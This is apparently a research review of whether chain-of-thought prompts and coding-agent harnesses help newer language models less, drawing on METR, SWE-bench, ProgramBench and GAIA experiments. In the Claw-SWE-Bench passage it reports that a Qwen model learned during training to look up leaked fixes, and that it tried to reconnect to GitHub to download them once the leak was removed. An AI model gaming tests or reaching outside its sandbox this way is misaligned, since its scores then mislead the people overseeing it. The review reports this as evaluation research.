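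The table compares the step-by-step prompt with the direct one. The last column counts only questions that the model answered correctly in all 25 trials. Five of the models were ordinary, and three were reasoning models like o3.

| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy, points | Change in questions always right, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | +13.5 | significant fall |
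| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | ordinary | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | +4.4, not significant | significant fall |
| o4-mini | reasoning | +3.1 | no notable change |
| o3-mini | reasoning | +2.9 | no notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reasoning | −3.3 | −13.1 |

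For the reasoning models, the prompt raised scores by at most about three points and made answers take 20 to 80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds. The non-reasoning models took 35 to 600% longer, but they were much faster without the prompt, so this added only 5 to 15 seconds.

With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average rose, but the last column shows that it was right every time on 34 fewer of the 198 questions. Meincke and colleagues think that written reasoning makes answers more variable, so a model occasionally gets an easy question wrong. That would matter in an agent, because one bad step can ruin a long task.

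The two Gemini Flash models come closest to a test of shrinkage, since one succeeded the other. The gain from the step-by-step prompt fell from 13.5 points to −3.3, a shrinkage of over 100%. But part of the older model's gain probably came from the direct prompt lowering its score. Given no instruction, most of the ordinary models wrote out some reasoning anyway, and the step-by-step prompt then had little effect. So relative to simply asking the question, the gain had mostly disappeared even without reasoning models.

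### From prompt to training

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, describes how reinforcement learning taught o1 to do what users had previously requested in prompts. The model learned to use its chain of thought, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On a 2024 competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says that telling such models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can hurt performance.

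OpenAI announced o1, a model trained specifically to reason step by step, 32 months after the January 2022 paper. The formula for overtaking time gives a much shorter period. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting was worth over 9 times the training compute, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a new model should make up that lead in a little over 11 months. That figure forecasts when a newer model without the prompt will match an older one with it, rather than when a model will be trained specifically to reason this way. Even before o1, ordinary models were already learning to reason this way from training data full of worked solutions.

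In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), GPT-5 with no special prompt solved 97 of 100 problems, matching GPT-4o with its best prompt. That prompt had raised GPT-4o's score by four points but did not improve GPT-5's. However, GPT-5 missed only three problems without the prompt, so the test had little room to detect a benefit.

### Retests in 2026

Later experiments mostly agree that the prompt has become less useful for models that reason by themselves. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. "Let's think step by step" added 14.1 points to the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, but only 2.3 to that of Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematical reasoning. Adding human-written solved examples to the prompt, the original 2022 technique, still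 raised Llama's score from 67.3% with just the question to as much as 80.3%, but it lowered Mathstral's from 83.8% to 74.2% or less. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that copying the examples' style and format distracts a model that already has its own way of working. A harness component that no longer helps can therefore lower a model's score as well as use extra tokens.

*ReasonLab* (2026) compared several prompting techniques of very different complexity. Five of them beat a direct prompt by 3.92 to 4.69 points, and none was clearly the best. The gains disappeared on models that reason natively. The paper's explanation is that all five techniques get the model to write a derivation before it answers. If so, a single change in training can make a whole family of techniques redundant.

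The measured gain from chain-of-thought depends heavily on what counts as a "direct answer". Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the baseline. They tested 29 open-weight models with two baselines. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

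Many models did not follow the request. They answered at length a third of the time even when the prompt forbade showing working "under any circumstances". *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports an extreme case in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions after the researchers switched off its thinking mode.

The reasoning still made the models much more accurate. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, Ariel and colleagues looked at the questions that models had answered at length despite being asked to answer directly. The models got 38.0% of these right, compared with 46.9% when told to reason and 17.7% when forced to answer at once. The most accurate model in the study, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with the step-by-step prompt than when asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points higher than when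 forced to.

Depending on the baseline, a researcher could correctly report either that Qwen4-Max has almost fully absorbed chain-of-thought prompting or that the technique is still worth 16 points. The model has absorbed the instruction to reason step by step, but it still needs to write out the steps, and those tokens cost money. For deciding whether to keep the instruction in a prompt, the requested baseline is a suitable comparison, and the plain question is a better one. The forced baseline tests whether a model can do without written reasoning.

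The choice of baseline can even reverse the trend. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found that more accurate models gained less over a baseline that requested direct answers, but more over one that forced them. The Wharton report's baseline only requested direct answers, so some of the decline it describes comes from models reasoning in the baseline. This problem will get harder to avoid, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off.

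On some tasks, the prompt still helps a recent model a lot. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2% to 42.7% on one level of a spatial reasoning test, while the older Qwen2.5-7B lost 15.6 points on the same level. On another level, most open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points, apparently because the reasoning used up tokens they needed for an answer in a strict data format. The prompt may have helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that is hard to stop from reasoning, because a strict answer format discourages the reasoning that open-ended questions invite without a prompt.

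Chain-of-thought prompting is close to a best case for absorption because it needs nothing from outside the model, it works on problems with checkable answers, and developers had an obvious way to train for it. Search tools and test runners are outside the model, so the 32 months for chain-of-thought prompting can't be used to predict how long their gains will last.

### METR's study of GPT-4 agents

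METR's experiment studied agents that act over many steps. It was meant to help testers choose a safety margin, the allowance for abilities that later improvements might unlock. The researchers assembled 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game and estimating unknown quantities. Question answering and reasoning made up about three-fifths of the weight. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

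The researchers wrote four harnesses, each more elaborate than the last:

- The basic harness had a short prompt, a loop, and tools for running bash and Python.
- The chat harness used OpenAI's message format and structured tool calls.
- The "all tools" harness added file editing, web browsing, image input and tools for structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
- The fullest harness also had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one.

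In the basic harness, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks as a pretrained model and 30% in its June 2023 release. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. The fullest harness raised the June release's score to 38%. Post-training added about three times as much as the harness work in percentage points, and about six times as much in logits.

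The eight-point harness gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so if the two runs were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. The fullest harness also used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because the rating model had to read everything too.

The 25-point gain from post-training is also less certain than it looks because, as with the broken SWE-bench baselines, the baseline was probably too low. A raw pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to act as an agent. The researchers spent only a day or two on prompts to make it act like one, and they say more effort would probably have raised its 5% score.

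The researchers never ran the raw model in the fuller harnesses, so nobody can say whether post-training shrank the harness gain. They did run GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four harnesses. In the fullest one, it trailed GPT-4 by an amount comparable to the post-training gain, which implies a score of very roughly 13%. GPT-4 scored well above that in the basic harness, at 30%. GPT-4 was the stronger model but not a later one, since both versions date from June 2023. The researchers had also tuned the harness mainly for GPT-4.

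Two popular open-source agents, an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than the basic harness with the same model. METR attributed this to small differences in prompts or harness code, which can easily lower performance by accident, but did not test which differences were responsible. Harness code did affect the LangChain agent, which performed very poorly until the researchers added their own code for cutting off long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long. Without such code, one huge output can push everything else out of the context window, and one stuck command can end the run. More recently, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that those two more elaborate harnesses had no advantage over METR's default ones.

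The 2024 figures could overstate what elicitation achieves because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked tasks whose difficulty would separate these agents, and they included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task. A wider range of difficulty would include more tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails, so the gaps between agents would be smaller.

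Other limits suggest that the results understate how much agents can be improved. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 for much of what these tasks required, so there might be more room for easy improvement in dangerous abilities that it had not trained for. The researchers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered one basic method and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. They also left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. They tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained the model well for the role, but they still expected substantial room for improvement.

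## Experiments with coding harnesses on successive models

On bug-fixing benchmarks, elaborate harnesses have mostly added less to newer models than to older ones. In the best-documented case, a new model in a minimal harness came close to or passed its predecessor's best harness scores within about three months. For writing whole programs from scratch, the pattern reverses, and only the stronger models benefit much from an elaborate harness. The samples are small, though, and developers have trained their models heavily on bug fixing, which could explain much of the difference.

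### Ten models in two harnesses

Hu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They ran five Qwen models from Alibaba and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on three benchmarks. Both harnesses stayed the same while the model changed, as the definition of shrinkage requires. However, the Qwen line mixes two product tiers, Plus and Max, so its models don't differ only by generation. The researchers also ran the models in non-thinking mode, which few people would choose for hard coding work.

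On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell by 56%, from 6.00 percentage points (18 extra repairs) with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points (8 extra repairs) with Qwen3.7-Max. With one run per configuration, this 3.3-point change has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the runs are independent. Comparing the harnesses and models task by task would reduce the error, but probably not enough to make the change convincing. The gap narrowed gradually across the five models, which slightly strengthens the evidence for a decline.

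The DeepSeek results are less regular. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 only slightly and the intermediate models more. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 34.3% against 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues see a threshold in these results: a weak model cannot make use of a complex harness, and a strong model can solve most of the tasks within its ability without one.

R1 may be a special case, however. Its runs in OpenCode lasted only 9 steps on average, compared with 75 for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), R1 solved none of 50 bug-fixing tasks in the harness SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V3, from two months later, solved 24% of them. R1 seems to have been bad at working in steps in any harness. Without R1, the DeepSeek line looks more like the Qwen line, where a substantial gain later almost disappears.

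Newer models may need OpenCode less partly because training has taught them to keep working on a task, which OpenCode may have helped older models do. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for 62 steps on average, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-V3. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar change within a single training run, where reinforcement learning on software tasks raised the average length of an attempt from 50 turns to 130.

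### Writing a program from scratch

The results differ on the other two benchmarks. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a finished program it can run and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The score depends on how many hidden tests the new program passes. GitTaskBench has 54 tasks that the agent must complete by navigating and using an existing code repository.

On ProgramBench, the weaker models did no better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, and only the latest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with it. On GitTaskBench, OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. A single GitTaskBench task changes the score by almost two points, so the exact models at which the benefit began are not reliable.

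The table shows what OpenCode added to the same two models on two of the benchmarks. The ProgramBench figures come from a later run on all 200 tasks.

| Model | Gain on SWE-bench Pro | Gain on ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.67 | 8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.34 |

The two benchmarks' scores are in different units because SWE-bench Pro gives no credit for a partly working repair. Even so, OpenCode helps DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, although the SWE-bench Pro results alone would suggest that it doesn't help the model.

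The ProgramBench gain may be slightly overstated. To save money, the researchers cut the step limit from the benchmark's usual 1,000 to 300. With Qwen3.7-Max, mini-SWE-agent uses a step for nearly every command, while OpenCode often runs several commands in one step, so a low limit hurts mini-SWE-agent more. But Qwen3.7-Max averaged only 104 steps in mini-SWE-agent, so most of its runs probably ended well before the limit.

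Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness to find out which parts of a harness matter. It is a version of mini-SWE-agent with five kinds of component that can be switched on separately. They tested it on the full ProgramBench set.

| Setup | Change with Qwen3.7-Max | Change with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
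| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

The file tools let the model read, write, edit and find files without composing shell commands. A to-do list helped a little. Instructions that the model could load as needed helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max. Together, the components recovered about 84% of OpenCode's gain for both models, with only 16% and 7% more prompt tokens than mini-SWE-agent.

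The successful subagents used tactics suited to ProgramBench specifically. One studied how the original program behaves, one compared its output with the new program's, and one reviewed the submission. Scores fell when the researchers instead tried general subagents for requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair.

Hu and colleagues think context compression lowered scores because it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. But compression also coincided with shorter runs. Qwen3.7-Max took 62 steps instead of 104, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 54 instead of 142. The scores may have dropped because the agents stopped early, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

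Much of the total gain came from better judgement about how long to explore. While rebuilding the data-processing tool jq, Qwen3.7-Max ran 133 experiments on the original program in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it ran 43 and passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, the model explored too little in mini-SWE-agent, running 3 experiments and passing 62% of the tests, compared with 45 experiments and 75% in NanoHarness. Neither example depends on information that only a harness can provide. Reinforcement learning could teach a model when to stop exploring, so later models may well absorb this part of the gain.

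Other help is harder to train into a model. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a password-recovery task on which the model GLM-5.3 ran almost the same command in a simple harness and in Claude Code. The command printed about 6 megabytes of text. The simple harness added all of it to the conversation, which made the next request too long, and the run failed. Claude Code saved the full text to a file and showed the model only a short excerpt, and the model solved the task. A more careful model might not have printed so much, but no model can recover once its next request is too long to send. The fix takes little code, however, and once someone adds it to the simple harness, it becomes part of the baseline and no longer counts as a harness gain.

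Product harnesses can also hinder the model. Codex starts background services inside its own terminal session, so they shut down when the session ends. It therefore fails tasks that require a service to keep running afterward.

### From Claude 3.7 to Claude 4

Hu and colleagues also collected public SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude models that people had run both in mini-SWE-agent and in a fuller harness (OpenHands, SWE-agent, or an entry listed only as "Tools"). In mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.80 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.93.

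| Harness | Gain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain, Claude 4 Sonnet | Old gain recovered | Shrinkage, points | Shrinkage, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.60 | 5.47 | 89% | 60% | 56% |
| SWE-agent | 9.60 | 4.07 | 126% | 58% | 53% |
| Tools | 10.40 | 7.47 | 117% | 28% | 19% |

For OpenHands, the share recovered is (64.93 − 52.80) / 13.60, or 89%. The new model in the minimal harness scored just below the old model's 66.40 in OpenHands, but above the old model's scores in the other two harnesses. The gain from OpenHands fell from 13.60 to 5.47 points, a shrinkage of 60%. The shrinkage is almost as large on the logit scale, so the 100% limit on scores explains little of the decline.

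Claude 4 Opus scored 67.60 in mini-SWE-agent, higher than all three of the old harness scores. But it is bigger and more expensive than either Sonnet, so it is not a like-for-like replacement. It still gained 5.60 points from the "Tools" harness.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* dates Claude 3.7 Sonnet to February 2025 and Claude 4 Opus to May 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet alongside Opus. Overtaking therefore took about three months, just below the range of four to sixteen months the compute-based formula gives for typical techniques. One pair of releases is not enough to test the formula.

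The OpenHands comparison has a more serious problem, because Hu and colleagues' old harness score almost certainly comes from five attempts per task. In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, Wang (April 2025) reported that OpenHands scored 60.6% with one attempt per task and 66.4% when a separately trained critic model chose the best of five. Adding Hu and colleagues' 13.60 points to the bare score of 52.80 gives exactly 66.40. The leaderboard allows such scores, and SWE-bench describes its entries as ranging from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review the results.

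With one attempt, OpenHands added only 7.8 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Claude 4 Sonnet alone improved on the older model's score by 156% of that gain, so it clearly overtook Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands. Using the single-attempt score strengthens that conclusion but weakens the evidence that OpenHands adds less to the newer model. If the newer OpenHands score also comes from a single attempt, the gain from OpenHands shrank by 30% (21% in logits) rather than 60%.

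Sampling error weakens the evidence further. The standard error for four runs of this size is about 4.3 points, so the uncorrected fall from 13.60 to 5.47 is a little under two standard errors, and the corrected fall of 2.3 points could easily be chance. The three harnesses are also measured against the same two baseline scores, so their results are not three independent confirmations.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* covers two later Claude models. Its comparison is better controlled, because one team ran every model in every harness with the same limit of 300 turns.

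| Benchmark | Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 1.4 |

Opus, the stronger model, gained much less from SWE-agent than Sonnet did on both benchmarks. In the minimal harness, Opus scored higher than Sonnet with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and came within 0.3 points of it on SWE-bench Pro. This is good evidence that a more capable model gains less from SWE-agent on bug fixes, but weaker evidence about successive generations, since Opus and Sonnet are different product lines. SWE-agent also added more to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the 4.07 points it had added to the older Claude 4 Sonnet on the public leaderboard. The two figures come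 from different teams and possibly different versions, but they don't suggest a steady decline from one Sonnet to the next.

More recent models score too close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified for the benchmark to show how much a fuller harness helps them. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, so a fuller harness could add at most three percentage points.

### Did training on bug fixes cause the shrinkage?

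Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation for their results. SWE-bench has been so popular that developers may have trained their models on similar tasks. If so, models have stopped needing harnesses for bug fixes in particular, and the same may not happen with other work.

Such training can have a large effect. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on software-repair tasks raised one small Qwen model from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This 42-point gain, with no increase in model size, is three times the largest harness gain in the Claude table.

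Qwen's developers generated about 800,000 software tasks with automatic checks and trained Qwen3-Coder-Next partly on transcripts from six harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands. On SWE-bench Verified, the model then scored 71.1% in mini-SWE-agent, 70.6% in SWE-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands, so the choice of harness made almost no difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a small model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a higher best score and still gained 7.6 points from SWE-agent. A model therefore doesn't have to be especially capable to stop benefiting from a harness on a benchmark.

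On bug fixes in other programming languages, the same Qwen model gained 6.6 points from SWE-agent and 8.1 from OpenHands. On SWE-bench Pro, it gained 4.0 points from SWE-agent. If the model had learned a general ability to work without these harnesses, the gains should have disappeared on these tasks too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the training tasks covered more than nine programming languages.

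Training data also affects which harness a model improves in. When the Qwen team trained on transcripts from one harness, scores in that harness rose steadily with more data, but the models did much worse in other harnesses. Training on OpenHands transcripts carried over poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent transcripts carried over moderately well to OpenHands. A developer that includes mini-SWE-agent transcripts in its training data will therefore tend to raise the baseline score and shrink the measured gain, while one that trains only in its own product may increase the gain.

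Newer kinds of task give some further support to the training explanation. The harness still helped the best models on ProgramBench, which SWE-bench's developers released in May 2026, probably too late to influence the training of the models that Hu and colleagues used. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark of 17 repositories to build from scratch, shows differences between harnesses for even newer models. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in one harness and 12 in another, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 and 11. Each figure comes from one run per task, so a difference of three could be luck.

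These tasks are also longer and more open-ended than bug fixes, so they might leave more for a harness to do even if developers had trained models on them for years. None of these studies ran one model in both harnesses before and after bug-fix training, which would separate the explanations.

Leaked answers are another possible cause. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that the test environments for languages other than Python still held the project's later history, including the real fix, which an agent could look up with an ordinary command. Removing that history lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Since a command line is enough to find such answers, a resourceful model may score well in a minimal harness without solving the problems itself. The Qwen team saw its model learn to look up answers during training.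 After the team removed the later history, the model tried to reconnect to GitHub and download the fix.

Task-specific training probably explains much of why the harness now helps less with bug fixes. Whatever the cause, the harness has become less useful to a company whose agents mainly fix bugs. But the cause matters a lot for forecasts about other kinds of work, for which nobody has yet generated 800,000 practice tasks.

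### A baseline that cannot submit its work

Zheng and colleagues also give an extreme example of a bad baseline. They wanted to test OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on 350 bug fixes in eight programming languages. OpenClaw normally finishes with a message to its user, but the SWE-bench grader accepts only a patch, so they wrote two adapters to connect OpenClaw to the grader.

With the bare adapter, the model received the issue and had to write a patch as text in its final answer. The full adapter let the model edit the files and then generated the patch from those edits. Using GLM 5.1 in both cases, OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks with the bare adapter and 73.4% with the full one. A later version of the paper, which averages three runs, gives 19.3% and 71.2%.

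In the later version, 69.1% of the bare adapter's patches failed to apply to the code. A wrong line number or a missing line break is enough to cause this. If every patch had applied and succeeded as often as the ones that did apply, the bare adapter would have scored about 62%. By this estimate, about 43 of the 52 points came from putting the answer in a valid format. As with GPT-4's early patches, the estimate is probably high, but it suggests that a new model could recover up to four-fifths of this gain just by formatting its patches correctly.

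With the full adapter in place, the differences between harnesses were smaller but still considerable. Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses with three models, three times each, totaling 22,050 attempts. The best and worst harnesses were 24.3 points apart on Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points apart on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the newest and generally the strongest of the three models. The nanobot harness trailed the best by 10.3 points on the Qwen model but only 2.1 on the DeepSeek model. These results fit the pattern of harness differences shrinking as models improve, but the models come from different developers, and none of the seven harnesses is a minimal baseline.

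### Thirty-five versions of one harness

Unlike the experiments described above, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the harness and kept the model fixed. It tested Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness that Alibaba designed for its own models. It ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

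The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% across releases of the harness, with an average of 30.5% and no significant trend (a rank correlation of 0.21 with release order, p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases had the highest score. Average token use rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The later versions sent longer instructions and tool descriptions with every request, and the model took 18% more turns.

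Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the ups and downs to changes in the harness, since the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But that level of agreement still implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release. If all 35 releases were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ by about 10 points. The observed range was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, but chance could account for much of the spread.

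Two features of the experiment may hide real progress. Every attempt had to finish within ten minutes, which penalises releases that make the model work longer. Alibaba was also launching new models over this period, so its developers had little reason to tune later releases for the old one. Much of their work was unrelated to solving more tasks, such as an update that added 4,740 lines of code for translation into other languages.

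In the formula for overtaking time, h is the factor by which a harness's value grows each year. For Qwen Code with this model, h was apparently close to 1, so its constant updates would not have delayed overtaking. Huang and colleagues found large gains in their harness-writing experiments, but their models started from a bare harness, whereas Qwen Code was already a working product in the first release tested.

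Frequent harness updates also make it hard to compare models in nominally the same harness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 18 releases a week for OpenCode and 12 for Codex. At that rate, two leaderboard entries made three months apart could be separated by more than 200 OpenCode releases.

### Similar scores at different costs

A harness can still change the cost of each solved task when it no longer raises a model's score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. With only 50 tasks, any of these differences could be noise.

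The harnesses differed much more in token use. With the Qwen model, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. The ratio was about the same with MiniMax M2.5.

The factor of 40 is probably too high, because Goose reports its tokens differently. Its figures come to fewer than 800 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that resends the whole conversation every turn could hardly use so few, so Goose's total may leave out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list accounting differences as one possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens the same way, and the ratio between them is 1.4 with the Qwen model and 1.8 with MiniMax.

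The harnesses also failed in different ways, which stayed much the same across both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode never submitted a wrong solution but often ran out of time. Someone who has to check an agent's work may care more about how it fails than about a few points of accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues calculated costs using fixed prices and allowing for the discount on repeated text. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running all 350 tasks cost $99 in the harness ZeroClaw and $41 in DeepSeek's own harness, with almost identical scores of 76.1% and 76.5%. Hermes scored higher than both, at 81.7%, and cost $36. The cheapest harness, GenericAgent, scored 71.5% and cost $12.

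With the newest models Hu and colleagues tested, an elaborate harness can be cheaper or more expensive than a simple one. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.7-Max used twice as many prompt tokens in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent and scored 2.67 points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same in both but used 37% fewer prompt tokens in OpenCode. OpenCode no longer makes much difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on these tasks, but a company that pays by the token might still want to keep it.

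## Experiments on assistant tasks, long tasks and optimisation

Outside bug fixing, stronger models do not reliably gain less from a harness. On one set of assistant questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured harness at the harder level, although differences in the tools provided may explain much of its gain. On long software tasks, Claude Code and Codex did no better than the general-purpose harnesses METR uses, so newer models had little gain to absorb. But on an open-ended optimisation task, giving a recent model some advice and regular fresh starts roughly doubled its score, mainly by getting it to work for longer.

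### Three harnesses on GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for a general-purpose assistant. A question can require web browsing, reading an attached file and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the final answer. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. Each model attempted each question three times in each harness. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Starace registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

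The baseline harness was a ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater harness, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

Starace predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. A software fault ended 314 of the Claude runs, so the table gives each gap twice, once with those runs counted as failures and once without them.

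| Model | Level 1, faults as failures | Level 1, faults excluded | Level 2, faults as failures | Level 2, faults excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With the faults excluded, Level 1 fits the prediction. The gap falls from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest Claude model, to 3 for Opus, the largest. At Level 2, the gap is large for all three Claude models and widest for Opus, at 28 points. Starace's statistical test showed that harness effects differ between models, but not in the predicted direction.

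Chance alone will produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores, even if the harnesses are equally good. For GPT-5.5, no two harnesses differ significantly at either level. The gaps also reflect both harnesses that raise scores and harnesses that lower them. Haiku's Level 1 gap is large because planner-then-executor cut its score from 46% to 23%. The gain over ReAct is more informative about absorption. The next table gives Level 2 scores with the faults excluded.

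| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gain from planner-actor-rater, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 0.09 |

Stronger Claude models gained more from planner-actor-rater, and the increase is steeper in logits than in points. This trend is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 21 to 35 points for Opus's gain and from 10 to 29 for Haiku's. GPT-5.5, which had the best ReAct score, gained almost nothing, and Starace concludes that a model's family predicts the gain better than its strength does. If Opus were Sonnet's successor, upgrading the model while keeping ReAct would recover only 16% of what planner-actor-rater added to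 Sonnet.

### Why Opus gained so much

Starace's registered plan called for identical tools, but the harnesses had different ones. The ReAct baseline kept a browser that the model operates page by page. The two planning harnesses had a text editor and a web search tool, which used the model developer's own search service where one was available. Opus's 28 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

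Only the two planning harnesses can be compared with equal tools. At Level 2, planner-actor-rater beat planner-then-executor by 26 points with Haiku, 3.5 with Sonnet and 1.3 with Opus. This fits the pattern Starace predicted, at least within the Claude family.

Opus scored almost the same in two quite different loops, so most of its gain over ReAct probably came from something they share, perhaps the search tool or the written plan. The number of tool calls suggests it was the search tool. Across the five models, ReAct averaged 22 calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 in the planning harnesses, and a page-by-page browser can easily take several calls to find what one search returns. Questions with attached documents, where searching should matter less, also showed no consistent extra benefit from planner-then-executor. But there were only 16 such questions, and some models got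 nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

If search was the main cause, the result resembles Evo-Bench, where adding a search tool helped far more than using a stronger model. But search alone would not explain why GPT-5.5 hardly improved with the same new tools.

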